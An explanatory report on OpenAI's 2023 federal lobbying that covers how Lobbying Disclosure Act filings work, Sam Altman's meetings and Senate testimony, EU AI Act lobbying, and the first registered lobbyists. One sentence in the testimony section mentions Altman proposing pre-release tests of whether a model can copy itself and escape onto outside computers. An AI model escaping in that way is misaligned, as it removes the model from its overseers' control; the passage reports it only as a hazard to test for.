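# OpenAI's federal lobbying spending in 2023

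## What US lobbying disclosures show and leave out

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying the US federal government in 2023, the year it registered its first federal lobbyists. That figure appears to cover only October to December. It comes from filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the 1995 law that requires paid federal lobbyists to register and to report their work, the issues they lobby on and the money involved.

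The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) restricts very little. Its text, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021), expressly leaves everyone free to lobby, including people who have broken the reporting rules. The law requires disclosure forms, which filers send to the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, who post them online. A registration (form LD-1) opens a lobbying engagement and names the lobbyists and the issues they expect to work on. A report (form LD-2) is then due every quarter until the engagement ends. The party that files is the registrant, and the party it lobbies for is the client. A company with lobbyists on its own payroll is both. If the company also hires an outside firm, the firm files separate forms with the company as its client.

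### Who has to register

Federal lobbying disclosure rules depend on the "lobbying contact", which is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official on a client's behalf. It must concern federal legislation, a rule or executive order, the running of a federal program (including contracts and grants), or a nomination that needs Senate approval. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the top ranks of the departments, generals and admirals, and political appointees in policy posts. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered, so a company can discuss policy with them without making a lobbying contact.

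"Lobbying activities" include lobbying contacts and the planning, research and background work done to support them. A lobbyist is a paid person who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities, over any three-month period. That is about one day a week for a full-time employee. An outside consultant's percentage is based only on the hours worked for that one client, so a few hours of lobbying can be enough.

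A person has to meet both halves of the test. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) has an example with two lawyers at one firm. The first spends 15 percent of her time for a client on lobbying and talks to officials; the second spends 25 percent and talks to none. Neither is a lobbyist, and the firm need not register for that client, whatever it earns from the work. (The Guidance does not have the force of law. The US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the LDA, and the two congressional officers explain how they read it.)

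Registration also depends on how much money is involved. The statute sets base thresholds of $10,000 in quarterly expenses for an organization with in-house lobbyists and $2,500 in quarterly income per client for a lobbying firm, and it requires adjustments for inflation every four years. The thresholds in force in 2023 were $14,000 and $3,000, according to a March 2021 notice in the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. They rose to $16,000 and $3,500 in January 2025. An organization that is below its threshold and expects to stay below it is exempt, but employing a lobbyist usually leads to registration, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Threshold Increases by $1,000* (2021), a law-firm note.

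Once someone meets these tests, the registrant has 45 days to file. The period starts on the day an employer hires someone to make more than one contact, or on the day of the second contact if that is earlier. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate give the example of an employee who spends a quarter of her time on a legislative issue and calls her congressman once, on June 1, with no plan to call again. Her company does not have to file at that point. In August her supervisor tells her to follow up, and she makes a second contact on August 5. The company then has 45 days from that date to file.

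Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023), which the law firm filed with OpenAI as its client, shows the delay in disclosure. It has an effective date of November 21 and a signature dated December 22. The filing was on time, but the engagement could proceed for that month without any public record. The form also has a column for government jobs that each lobbyist held in the previous 20 years, which is how reporters can tell that a lobbyist once worked for a particular senator.

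### The quarterly report, line by line

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), an LD-2 for the last quarter of 2025, shows how the form is laid out. The first lines list OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the operating company that files OpenAI's lobbying reports, as both registrant and client. The year and quarter follow, with boxes to mark an amended report, a final report or a quarter without lobbying. Reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends, or on the next business day if the 20th day falls on a weekend or holiday, so reports for October to December 2023 were due on January 22, 2024.

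On the quarterly disclosure form, a lobbying firm reports its income from the client on line 12, and a company that lobbies for itself reports its total lobbying expenses on line 13. Each filer ticks a box if the amount is less than $5,000 and otherwise gives a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. A firm that earned $5,700 therefore reports $10,000, and a quarterly figure of $260,000 represents an estimate between $255,000 and $265,000.

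The "good faith" standard gives filers a fair amount of room in estimating their lobbying expenses. The Lobbying Disclosure Act has no record-keeping rules, and the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate accept any reasonable system that a filer follows honestly. One organization might have its professional staff track the share of their time spent on lobbying, then apply the average to salaries and overhead. Another might report the whole budget of its Washington office, plus lobbying trips to Washington and outside lobbyists. Two companies doing much the same lobbying could therefore report quite different totals.

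Reported spending also depends on the accounting method selected on line 14. Method A uses the LDA's own definitions. Method B is for charities and other nonprofits that already report lobbying to the tax authorities under section 6033(b)(8) of the Internal Revenue Code. Method C is for businesses and trade associations subject to section 162(e), which denies a tax deduction for lobbying costs. Under B and C, filers enter their tax figure, which includes state lobbying and "grass-roots" campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators, and they may not subtract those costs. But the tax rules count contacts with fewer executive officials. An organization that chooses a tax method must use it for the whole calendar year. Comparisons between companies, or between years for one company, are reliable only if the method is the same.

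The rest of the form describes the lobbying, with a separate page for each issue code, a three-letter category from a fixed list. OpenAI's specimen has pages for CPI (computer industry), CPT (copyright, patent and trademark) and SCI (science and technology). On each page the filer enters:

| Line | Entry | In OpenAI's specimen |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Issue code | CPI, CPT and SCI, one to a page |
| 16 | Specific issues | Short phrases such as artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy |
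| 17 | Bodies contacted | House and Senate on every page; the White House Office under CPI and SCI; the Commerce and Labor departments under SCI |
| 18 | Lobbyists active on the issue | Four employees under CPI and SCI, two of them also under CPT |
| 19 | Interest of any foreign entity | No entity named |

OpenAI's lobbyists reported copyright work under two issue codes, CPI and CPT, so a search for only one would miss part of it. Line 17 lists the bodies contacted, such as "U.S. Senate", but not the senator, the date or the number of meetings. The dollar amount on line 13 covers the whole report, so the form doesn't show how much went to copyright and how much to cybersecurity.

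Line 16 should be the most informative part of the form. The statute calls for bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", and the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate ask for enough description that a member of the public can understand the issue without looking anything up. OpenAI's entry lists no bill numbers, so a reader cannot tell from it which bills, if any, its lobbyists discussed that quarter.

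The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks the accuracy of a random sample of lobbying reports every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO interviewed the filers behind 101 quarterly reports and asked for supporting documents. It estimated that filers could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of reports, and that in about 2 percent of those the reported amount was off by $10,000 or more. This suggests that reported amounts are mostly accurate, but it reveals much less about unreported lobbying, because the law does not require GAO to look for organizations that failed to register or to establish whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate have no general power to audit. Knowing violations of the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000,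 and corrupt ones up to five years in prison, but the US Attorney's office told GAO of no civil or criminal enforcement action under the LDA in 2025.

### Why outside firms' fees do not go on top

A company that lobbies for itself has to include in its lobbying expenses everything it pays to outside lobbying firms, which report the same money as income. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate apply this rule to every outside payment for lobbying, whether or not the recipient files its own reports, and to the part of any trade association dues that pays for lobbying.

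Suppose a company spends $100,000 in a quarter on its own lobbying staff and their overhead, and pays two outside firms $60,000 and $40,000. The company reports expenses of $200,000, and the firms report income of $60,000 and $40,000. Adding all three reports gives $300,000, which double-counts the $100,000 paid to the outside firms. The correct total is the company's own figure of $200,000. If the company had employed no lobbyists and filed nothing, the correct total would be the sum of the two firms' income.

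The rule also allows a rough check on any company's filing, since its reported expenses should exceed the income its outside firms report. Roll Call's *Common Filing Errors Obscure Lobby Reports* (2010) covered a study by CQ MoneyLine, a money-in-politics database, which found that organizations had apparently left outside fees out of their own reports and so understated their lobbying spending by at least $338 million over 12 years. The study is old, but the mistake is easy to make, and it may explain a total that looks too low.

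Most journalists take their annual totals from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles data on lobbying and campaign money. Its downloadable data puts lobbying firms' income and companies' expenses in a single "Amount" column, which can lead to double counting. In *Income vs Expenses*, a thread on the organization's data forum, Bach (2025) asked how to tell the two apart. Dan Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, replied that one field marks the reports filed by lobbying firms, and that users should add up only the records with another marker, ind='y', to avoid counting money twice. He said that the total for a full year since 2008 is the sum of all four quarterly reports, and confirmed that an accurate dollar figure for a single issue cannot be calculated.

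Publishers calculate lobbying totals differently, and more than one total for OpenAI's 2023 spending is in circulation. Legis1, a data company that publishes its own rankings, attributes differences between published totals to later amendments, the treatment of subsidiaries, and different ways of counting organizations that have both in-house lobbyists and outside firms.

### What the filings leave out

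The LDA lists 19 kinds of communication that are not lobbying contacts. One is testimony before a congressional committee, so the Senate testimony that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave in May 2023 did not count. The law also exempts comments that a company files in a public agency proceeding, speeches and articles, requests for a meeting that don't try to persuade, and written (but not spoken) answers to an official's request for specific information. The reason for exempting testimony and public comments is easy to see, since anyone can read them, but the case is weaker for written answers to a congressional office, which may never become public.

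A registered company may have to report the cost of preparing an exempt communication. If its staff prepare testimony partly for use in private meetings with senators, the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate treat that work as lobbying activity, and the company must include the cost in its lobbying expenses.

A chief executive who flies to Washington a few times a year will rarely spend 20 percent of their working time in any quarter on lobbying, so the company usually leaves the executive's name off its forms. If the company is already a registrant, it still has to report the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary. A company where no employee meets the definition of a lobbyist files no reports of its own, however many members of Congress its chief executive meets. This is probably the largest gap in the system for a young company with a famous founder and a small policy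 staff.

Lobbying disclosures can also leave out strategic advisers. A former official who plans a campaign, drafts the arguments and suggests whom to call, but leaves the calls to others, is not a lobbyist under the LDA. If the client is a registered company, it should include the adviser's fee in its reported lobbying expenses, without naming the adviser. If neither the client nor the adviser's firm has a lobbyist, neither files a disclosure.

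The law also covers only federal lobbying. Meetings with governors, state legislators or European officials are not lobbying contacts, and Method A excludes their cost from the total unless the work was also meant for federal lobbying. The same rule applies to advertisements that urge voters to call their representatives. A company could spend heavily to fight a state bill and report none of that spending to Congress, so a federal figure is a poor measure of a company's total political spending.

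Registrants and their lobbyists report certain political contributions twice a year on form LD-203, separately from the lobbying expenses on the LD-2. The recipients covered by the LDA include federal candidates, party committees and the fundraising committees of individual politicians, but not super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums to spend independently of candidates. Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission.

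Finally, filers need not state whether the client supports or opposes a bill. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* draws on an outside firm's filings and lists four AI bills that the firm mentioned, including the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act and the CREATE AI Act of 2023. Each entry gives only the bill's number, title and sponsor, so it doesn't show whether the firm's lobbyists wanted the bill passed, amended or stopped. Readers can look for a company's position on a bill in its testimony, letters and public statements.

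## January to September 2023: testimony and meetings before OpenAI had registered lobbyists

OpenAI had no registration in the federal lobbying database during the first nine months of 2023, although its chief executive was meeting dozens of members of Congress. In *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray*, published by Politico on June 20, Izaguirre (2023) counted nearly 140 filers that mentioned AI in their disclosures for January to March, 67 of them technology companies. More than 30 had taken up the subject only in the previous two quarters. Izaguirre noted that OpenAI had not yet registered but planned to hire a chief congressional lobbyist.

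### Altman's meetings with lawmakers

Altman spent part of the last week of January in Washington, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023), he explained to lawmakers what the chatbot could and could not do, and told them that OpenAI was on the path to "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can think and understand at a human level. That month he also previewed GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, at an off-the-record breakfast that the Aspen Institute, a think tank, held for members of Congress.

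The breakfast appears in The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023), the fullest contemporary account of these meetings. Lawmakers and the Biden administration told the newspaper that, by June 7, Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, as well as Vice President Kamala Harris and cabinet members. A single dinner accounted for 60 people in that count.

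May was the busiest month. Altman joined the chief executives of Microsoft, Google and Anthropic for a White House meeting with Harris, and on the same trip he discussed regulatory ideas with Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. On May 15 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Republican, hosted the dinner at the Capitol. Altman took questions for two and a half hours and demonstrated ChatGPT, asking it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu. The next day he testified in the Senate, briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee and had dinner with Senator Mark Warner and more than a dozen other senators. Newsio (2023) reported that he also spoke at an event that House Speaker Kevin McCarthy attended.

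Altman asked for some of these meetings, but Congress wanted them too. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (Goba, 2023) described the mid-May visit as part of an effort by House leaders to teach members about AI, which had included a briefing by two MIT professors in April. Unlike the professors, Altman ran a company that Congress was thinking of regulating. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told KTVZ that it seemed "very very bad" for him to put on a "magic show" for the regulators on the eve of the hearing.

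Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of public policy, led a team of five. OpenAI also had an ally in Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told The New York Times that he and Altman commented on each other's draft memos and blog posts, and that the two companies coordinated their messages before the White House meeting. Microsoft would report any lobbying it did for the companies' shared positions under its own name.

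### The Senate testimony of May 16

Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The transcript is in the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). In his opening remarks, Altman suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". He said his written statement, which OpenAI published as *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), also covered safety requirements for the most powerful models, ways to keep those requirements up to date, and global coordination.

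Altman became more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would impose as "queen or king for a day". He said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licenses. He would also set safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. This went further than IBM's position. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, and she told Senator Lindsey Graham she didn't think a new agency was needed.

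The threshold would determine who needed a license. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to train a model, but that he would prefer to base the threshold on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and to help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was not meant for "what these models are capable of today". OpenAI was therefore proposing a requirement that probably would not have applied to its existing products.

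Altman's written answers to follow-up questions, dated June 22, were more cautious than his testimony. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run, but he listed the definition of such models as an open question. When Kennedy asked what Congress should consider most important in AI legislation, Altman left out the new agency and the independent audits that he had proposed to Kennedy in person. Kennedy also asked for a specific list of tests that a model has to pass. Altman instead described OpenAI's internal review process and enclosed the company's published safety report on GPT-4. He did not withdraw any of his earlier proposals, but five weeks after the hearing they were no closer to being a bill.

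On copyright, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to commit not to train models on artists' and songwriters' copyrighted works without their consent. He did not commit, but said that creators "deserve control over how their creations are used" and that OpenAI was talking to artists about how to pay them. He was firmer in a written answer to Senator Thom Tillis, saying that OpenAI opposed any policy that would limit who may learn from a work. He added that many content owners could already keep their work out of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in training. That approach would leave creators to opt out instead of requiring companies to get their consent first, as Blackburn wanted.

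Altman called the power of AI models to manipulate and persuade people, including voters, one of his "areas of greatest concern". He told Senator Josh Hawley that some regulation would be wise, especially rules that let people know when they are talking to an AI or looking at generated content. Senator Amy Klobuchar said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the draft sent voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Altman replied that OpenAI's models refuse some requests and that its monitoring could detect someone producing such tweets in bulk. He took no position on the bill Klobuchar had just mentioned on AI in political advertising.

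Hawley also proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court. Altman said clearer laws would "definitely" be good. He told Senator Richard Durbin in writing that AI companies, businesses that build on their models, and users should share responsibility, and warned that overly strict liability could lead to heavily censored products.

Durbin said at the hearing that he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman next testified before Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down American AI.

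### Would licensing protect established companies?

Many critics thought that OpenAI had a commercial reason to ask for licenses. The economist Joshua Gans argued that licensing would keep some startups out of the market, because a startup looking for investors would face the risk and delay of getting its product licensed under criteria that established companies had helped to write. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* described the testimony as a request for protection from open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. At the hearing itself, Marcus warned of "regulatory capture", which usually means that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. He feared rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it".

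Some critics had interests of their own. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Andreessen, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, had railed against regulatory capture in AI. Izaguirre listed the firm among the filers new to AI lobbying, with $330,000 in lobbying spending on all subjects.

Altman told Senator Peter Welch that the regulatory pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few other leading developers, and that Congress should avoid burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, but he said they would still have to "comply with things" because smaller models can also cause great harm. Later in May, he and two coauthors wrote that projects below "a significant capability threshold" should not need licenses or audits.

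Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, instead took that statement as evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep most AI unregulated. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, said Altman's proposals did not go far enough and should include limits on police use of AI and on biometric data.

Altman's reply is convincing for a startup whose models are far below the threshold. It is weaker for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, because that company would need a license just as it became a serious competitor. Altman also told Ossoff that a threshold based on computing power might have to fall as algorithms improve, and a lower threshold would bring in smaller developers. He told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the leading edge had dangers but also benefits, because the government would have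 fewer companies to watch. These statements do not show that he was insincere about the risks, and Marcus, who sat next to him, said that his sincerity was apparent. But even a sincere safety proposal could favor OpenAI. How much it did so depended on the threshold and the cost of a license, and Altman had not specified either.

### Which activities required disclosure

Altman's testimony and his written answers to the senators were exempt from the lobbying rules, but privately discussing ideas for AI legislation with Schumer or Harris would ordinarily be a lobbying contact. The House dinner is harder to classify, because a product demonstration need not concern legislation. The exemption for speeches applies to those available to the public, so it would not cover an off-the-record breakfast.

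Altman very likely made more than one lobbying contact, but to count as a lobbyist he would also have had to spend at least 20 percent of his working time in a quarter, about 13 days, on lobbying. Press accounts describe two trips to Washington between April and June, the second lasting two days, and he was also touring 17 cities abroad around that time. He probably stayed below the threshold, though only OpenAI could know how much time he spent preparing for the meetings.

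No public source shows how members of Makanju's team divided their time either, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI should have registered earlier.

The law firm DLA Piper had been advising OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, since at least the spring of 2023 on how to testify before Congress and charm lawmakers, according to a September Politico report summarized by Beberness in *AI Update*. The summary mistakenly places a "genuine and authentic" performance by Altman in court that week. The phrase comes from Senator Richard Blumenthal's closing remarks at the May hearing. DLA Piper had earlier lobbied for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman told the senators that he disagreed with the letter's approach.

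Such advice alone did not require registration, and DLA Piper did not register as a lobbyist for OpenAI until the last quarter of the year. Whether it should have registered sooner depends on whom its staff contacted and how they spent their time working for OpenAI, neither of which is public.

### OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act

More is known about what OpenAI asked for in Europe, because a journalist used freedom of information requests to get European Commission records on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME on June 20, reports that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and that the company sent a seven-page white paper that September.

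OpenAI's main concern was the "high risk" category, which carried strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not fall into it merely because someone could use them in risky ways. It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work, and said labeling rules elsewhere in the act would be enough. It also wanted to update its models quickly for safety reasons without a lengthy official assessment first, and sought exceptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

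The text that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023, largely matched these requests. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk and no longer included the disputed amendment. Providers of foundation models had fewer duties, which included assessing risks, preventing illegal content and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. This was Parliament's version, and negotiations on the law were still to come, although TIME called it the final text. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. It is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced the text, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing.

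OpenAI told TIME that it had sent the paper at the request of EU policymakers, that the act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson added that the company had backed the separate category for foundation models.

In Washington, OpenAI supported licenses for more powerful models that did not yet exist, while in Brussels it opposed strict rules for the models it was already selling. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, saw a contradiction between asking politicians for regulation and resisting it when they proposed some, but both positions would have left OpenAI's current products lightly regulated.

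### The Senate AI Insight Forum

In September 2023 Altman attended the first AI Insight Forum, which Schumer organized to teach senators about the technology. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also attended, as did labor leaders and civil society groups, according to a press report reposted by OODA Loop. Participants discussed whether an independent agency should oversee parts of AI, an idea Altman had proposed in May. The forum was held behind closed doors and was not a committee hearing, so the exemption for testimony may not have covered what he told the senators there.

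## October to December 2023: the first lobbyists and the $260,000

OpenAI's first registered lobbyists started work a few weeks after Schumer's September forum. Tony Samp and Steven Phillips of DLA Piper, which had coached Altman for his testimony, began lobbying for the company on October 2, 2023. Chan Park, a new employee, began on October 3. The public learned of both registrations on November 17, when *OpenAI registers to lobby* (Oprysko, 2023) described them in Politico's daily lobbying newsletter.

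OpenAI's board dismissed Altman the same day, shortly before the newsletter went out. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the 45-day deadlines for the two registrations fell on November 16 and 17.

### DLA Piper and Chan Park

Samp led DLA Piper's AI policy practice. He had been the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. He had also worked for Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who helped lead the Senate's work on AI with Schumer. Phillips disclosed no government posts.

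Park joined OpenAI in October as head of U.S. policy and partnerships. He had worked in Congress for eight years, where he was an attorney on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and then as a lobbyist for about five, first at Monument Advocacy, a firm with many clients, and from 2019 at Microsoft. His last title at Microsoft was senior director of congressional affairs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on ‘Hard’ Regulation Task* (December 2023). OpenAI was still advertising for a congressional lead when Park's registration became public, so it evidently planned to employ more than one in-house lobbyist.

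Park is the only one of OpenAI's seven lobbyists that quarter reported to have worked at Microsoft. Hiring him gave OpenAI someone who already knew how its largest investor dealt with Congress, but it doesn't show that the two companies lobbied jointly. A technology lobbyist told Politico in November that the companies had always sent separate representatives to AI forums in Congress, but expected people to see them as "much more intertwined" after that month's events.

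### Akin Gump and the week of Altman's dismissal

OpenAI and Altman agreed on his return late on November 21, the day Akin Gump's registration took effect. Bloomberg Law noted the overlap, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI hired the firm because of the crisis. Akin Gump had already represented OpenAI in Microsoft's latest multibillion-dollar investment, as the firm announced in *Akin Advises OpenAI in Its Multibillion-Dollar Partnership with Microsoft*.

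Lobbyists interviewed for *How the OpenAI ouster that wasn't is playing on K Street* (Oprysko, 2023) said the upheaval at OpenAI had not made their work on AI policy more urgent. Some expected lawmakers to start asking how AI companies were governed, not only how their models worked. Some thought the episode would make members of Congress more wary of Altman, while others thought that winning against his own board had strengthened his position.

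Akin Gump listed four lobbyists. The table gives the government posts of all seven people who lobbied for OpenAI in the quarter. This information comes from the disclosures and, for Park, from press accounts.

| Lobbyist | Employer and start date | Government posts |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Samp | DLA Piper, October 2 | Senior policy adviser to Senator Heinrich; senior legislative assistant to Heinrich when he was in the House, and to Representative Lampson |
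| Steven Phillips | DLA Piper, October 2 | None disclosed |
| Chan Park | OpenAI, October 3 | Attorney, Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Ed Pagano | Akin Gump, November 21 | Senior counsel, Senate Judiciary Committee (1997–2004); chief of staff to Senator Leahy (2005–11); deputy assistant to the president and Senate liaison (2012–14); adviser to Senator Harkin (2014) |
| Reginald Babin | Akin Gump, November 21 | Legal fellow and associate counsel on a contracting oversight subcommittee (2013–14); counsel and legislative director to Representative Richmond (2014–17); counsel and then chief counsel to Senator Schumer (2017–22) |
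| Hans Rickhoff | Akin Gump, November 21 | None disclosed |
| Casey Higgins | Akin Gump, November 21 | Law clerk, House Budget Committee (2009–10); counsel to Representative Paul Ryan (2011–15); trade counsel, House Ways and Means Committee (2015); assistant for policy and trade counsel to Ryan as Speaker (2015–19) |

Several of these people had worked for the senators and committees that mattered most to OpenAI. Babin had left Schumer's office the year before Schumer organized the forums. Park and Pagano had worked for the Judiciary Committee, whose subcommittee heard Altman in May. Higgins had worked for a Republican Speaker, which was useful in a House that Republicans controlled. OpenAI may well have been paying partly for these connections, but the disclosure forms do not identify which offices each lobbyist contacted.

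### The issues they disclosed

All three registrations described the expected work in broad terms. DLA Piper cited proposals and oversight affecting the "safe development and deployment" of AI. Park's registration covered AI research and development. Akin Gump entered "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence" and chose three issue codes: CPI (computer industry), CSP (consumer issues and safety) and SCI (science and technology).

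DLA Piper's wording is the closest to Altman's testimony because it mentions safety. But almost any AI bill affects how companies develop or deploy the technology, so a lobbyist could have used the same phrase whether working for or against strict rules. Akin Gump's description is even broader. None of the three descriptions mentions licenses, a new agency or independent audits, which were the main proposals Altman had made to Senator Kennedy.

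By January, the disclosed subjects were more numerous and more specific than the research and development in Park's registration. Axios' *2023 tech lobbying in review* (2024), based on federal disclosures, lists AI, copyright, journalism, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy among the issues OpenAI lobbied on. A registration lists only the issues a filer expects to work on, so the difference is not improper.

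### Which bills

Axios also counted three AI bills from 2023 among the subjects of OpenAI's lobbying, without naming them. The best clue to their identity is ProPublica's page on DLA Piper's work for OpenAI, which combines several quarters and lists four bills. One of them is Representative Ted Lieu's Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024, which he introduced after the quarter had ended. Leaving it out gives three bills, all from 2023:

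- The CREATE AI Act (S. 2714), sponsored by Heinrich, would set up a national resource to give researchers computing power and data for AI work.
- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770), sponsored by Senator Klobuchar, would ban deceptive AI-generated material about candidates for federal office.
- The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), sponsored by Senator John Thune, a Republican, would set transparency and accountability requirements for some AI systems. It appears to be the November bill that Bloomberg Law described, under which internet platforms would have to tell users when they are using AI.

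The number of bills matches, but they may not be the same bills. Axios was describing OpenAI's lobbying as a whole, and the company and DLA Piper could have reported different bills. Legis1 also links OpenAI to the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which House members introduced in late December 2023 and which could be one of the three. The three Senate bills still seem the most likely candidates for the fourth quarter.

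If these are the right bills, Samp's firm was lobbying on a bill sponsored by his former employer, Heinrich. That bill would mainly fund research, which made it easy for an AI company to discuss. The Klobuchar bill dealt with election manipulation, one of the risks Altman had stressed in May. None of the three bills would have created the licensing agency he had proposed.

OpenAI said in January 2024 that it had not yet taken sides on any bill. This is compatible with the disclosures, since a company can lobby on a bill without endorsing or opposing it, for example by asking for a new definition or warning about a particular clause. By its own account, then, OpenAI neither supported nor opposed the three bills in 2023.

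### Copyright

The Axios review shows that OpenAI disclosed lobbying on copyright in 2023. Akin Gump did not select the copyright code, CPT, in its registration, although Hogan Lovells, which OpenAI engaged in January 2024, did select it. The missing code is weak evidence about what Akin Gump's lobbyists discussed, because the firm's description was broad enough to include a copyright bill that dealt with AI.

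Copyright became more pressing for OpenAI on December 27, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train their models. The suit may help explain why journalism was among the lobbying subjects, although OpenAI had other reasons to discuss it, including its licensing negotiations with publishers. The available disclosures do not show whether the company's lobbyists repeated the position on copyright that Altman had given Senator Tillis in June.

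In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI also submitted written comments to the U.S. Copyright Office for its public study of AI and copyright. These comments, which are exempt from the lobbying rules, were separate from the work that Park and the two firms reported, and more open.

The Copyright Office's rules on private meetings are also stricter than the LDA's. On May 28, 2024, Park and Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, met officials there for half an hour as part of the same study. OpenAI then had to file a letter, *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024), which gives the meeting's date and length and names the participants on both sides. A quarterly lobbying report would not have included the date or the officials' names.

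### Why $260,000 is a figure for one quarter

Axios reported that OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023. *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same amount, citing OpenSecrets. Both present it as an annual total, which is correct but easy to misread.

OpenAI reported no lobbying in the first nine months of 2023, as Raw Story noted, and Park began work as its first in-house lobbyist on October 3. The company's total for the year therefore came entirely from October to December. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) reported that OpenAI disclosed $340,000 for January to March 2024, an increase of 30 percent. Dividing $340,000 by 1.3 gives about $261,500 for the previous quarter, which matches $260,000 once the percentage is rounded.

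The difference matters when comparing OpenAI with companies that lobbied all year. The amounts below come from the Axios review.

| Company | October to December 2023 | All of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $260,000 |
| Microsoft | $2.1 million | $9 million |
| Apple | $3 million | $9.6 million |
| Google | $2.8 million | $12 million |
| Amazon | $4.5 million | $17.8 million |
| Meta | $4.7 million | $19.3 million |

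Microsoft spent about 35 times as much as OpenAI over the year, but only about eight times as much in the fourth quarter, the one quarter when both were lobbying. OpenAI's $260,000 for that quarter was still far below what the largest technology companies spent, but it was already similar to the quarterly averages of some smaller ones. Snap spent $860,000 in 2023, or $215,000 a quarter, and Andreessen Horowitz spent $950,000, or about $238,000 a quarter.

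The $260,000 should already include the fees of DLA Piper and Akin Gump. It reflects slightly less than a full quarter's activity, because Akin Gump worked for OpenAI for only the last 41 days of the year.

### The $380,000 figure

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favors mandatory safety rules for AI, put OpenAI's 2023 lobbying spending at $380,000. It did not explain its method, but said the money paid for both OpenAI's first in-house lobbyist and outside firms. The extra $120,000 most likely comes from adding the firms' reported income to OpenAI's own total, which would count the fees twice.

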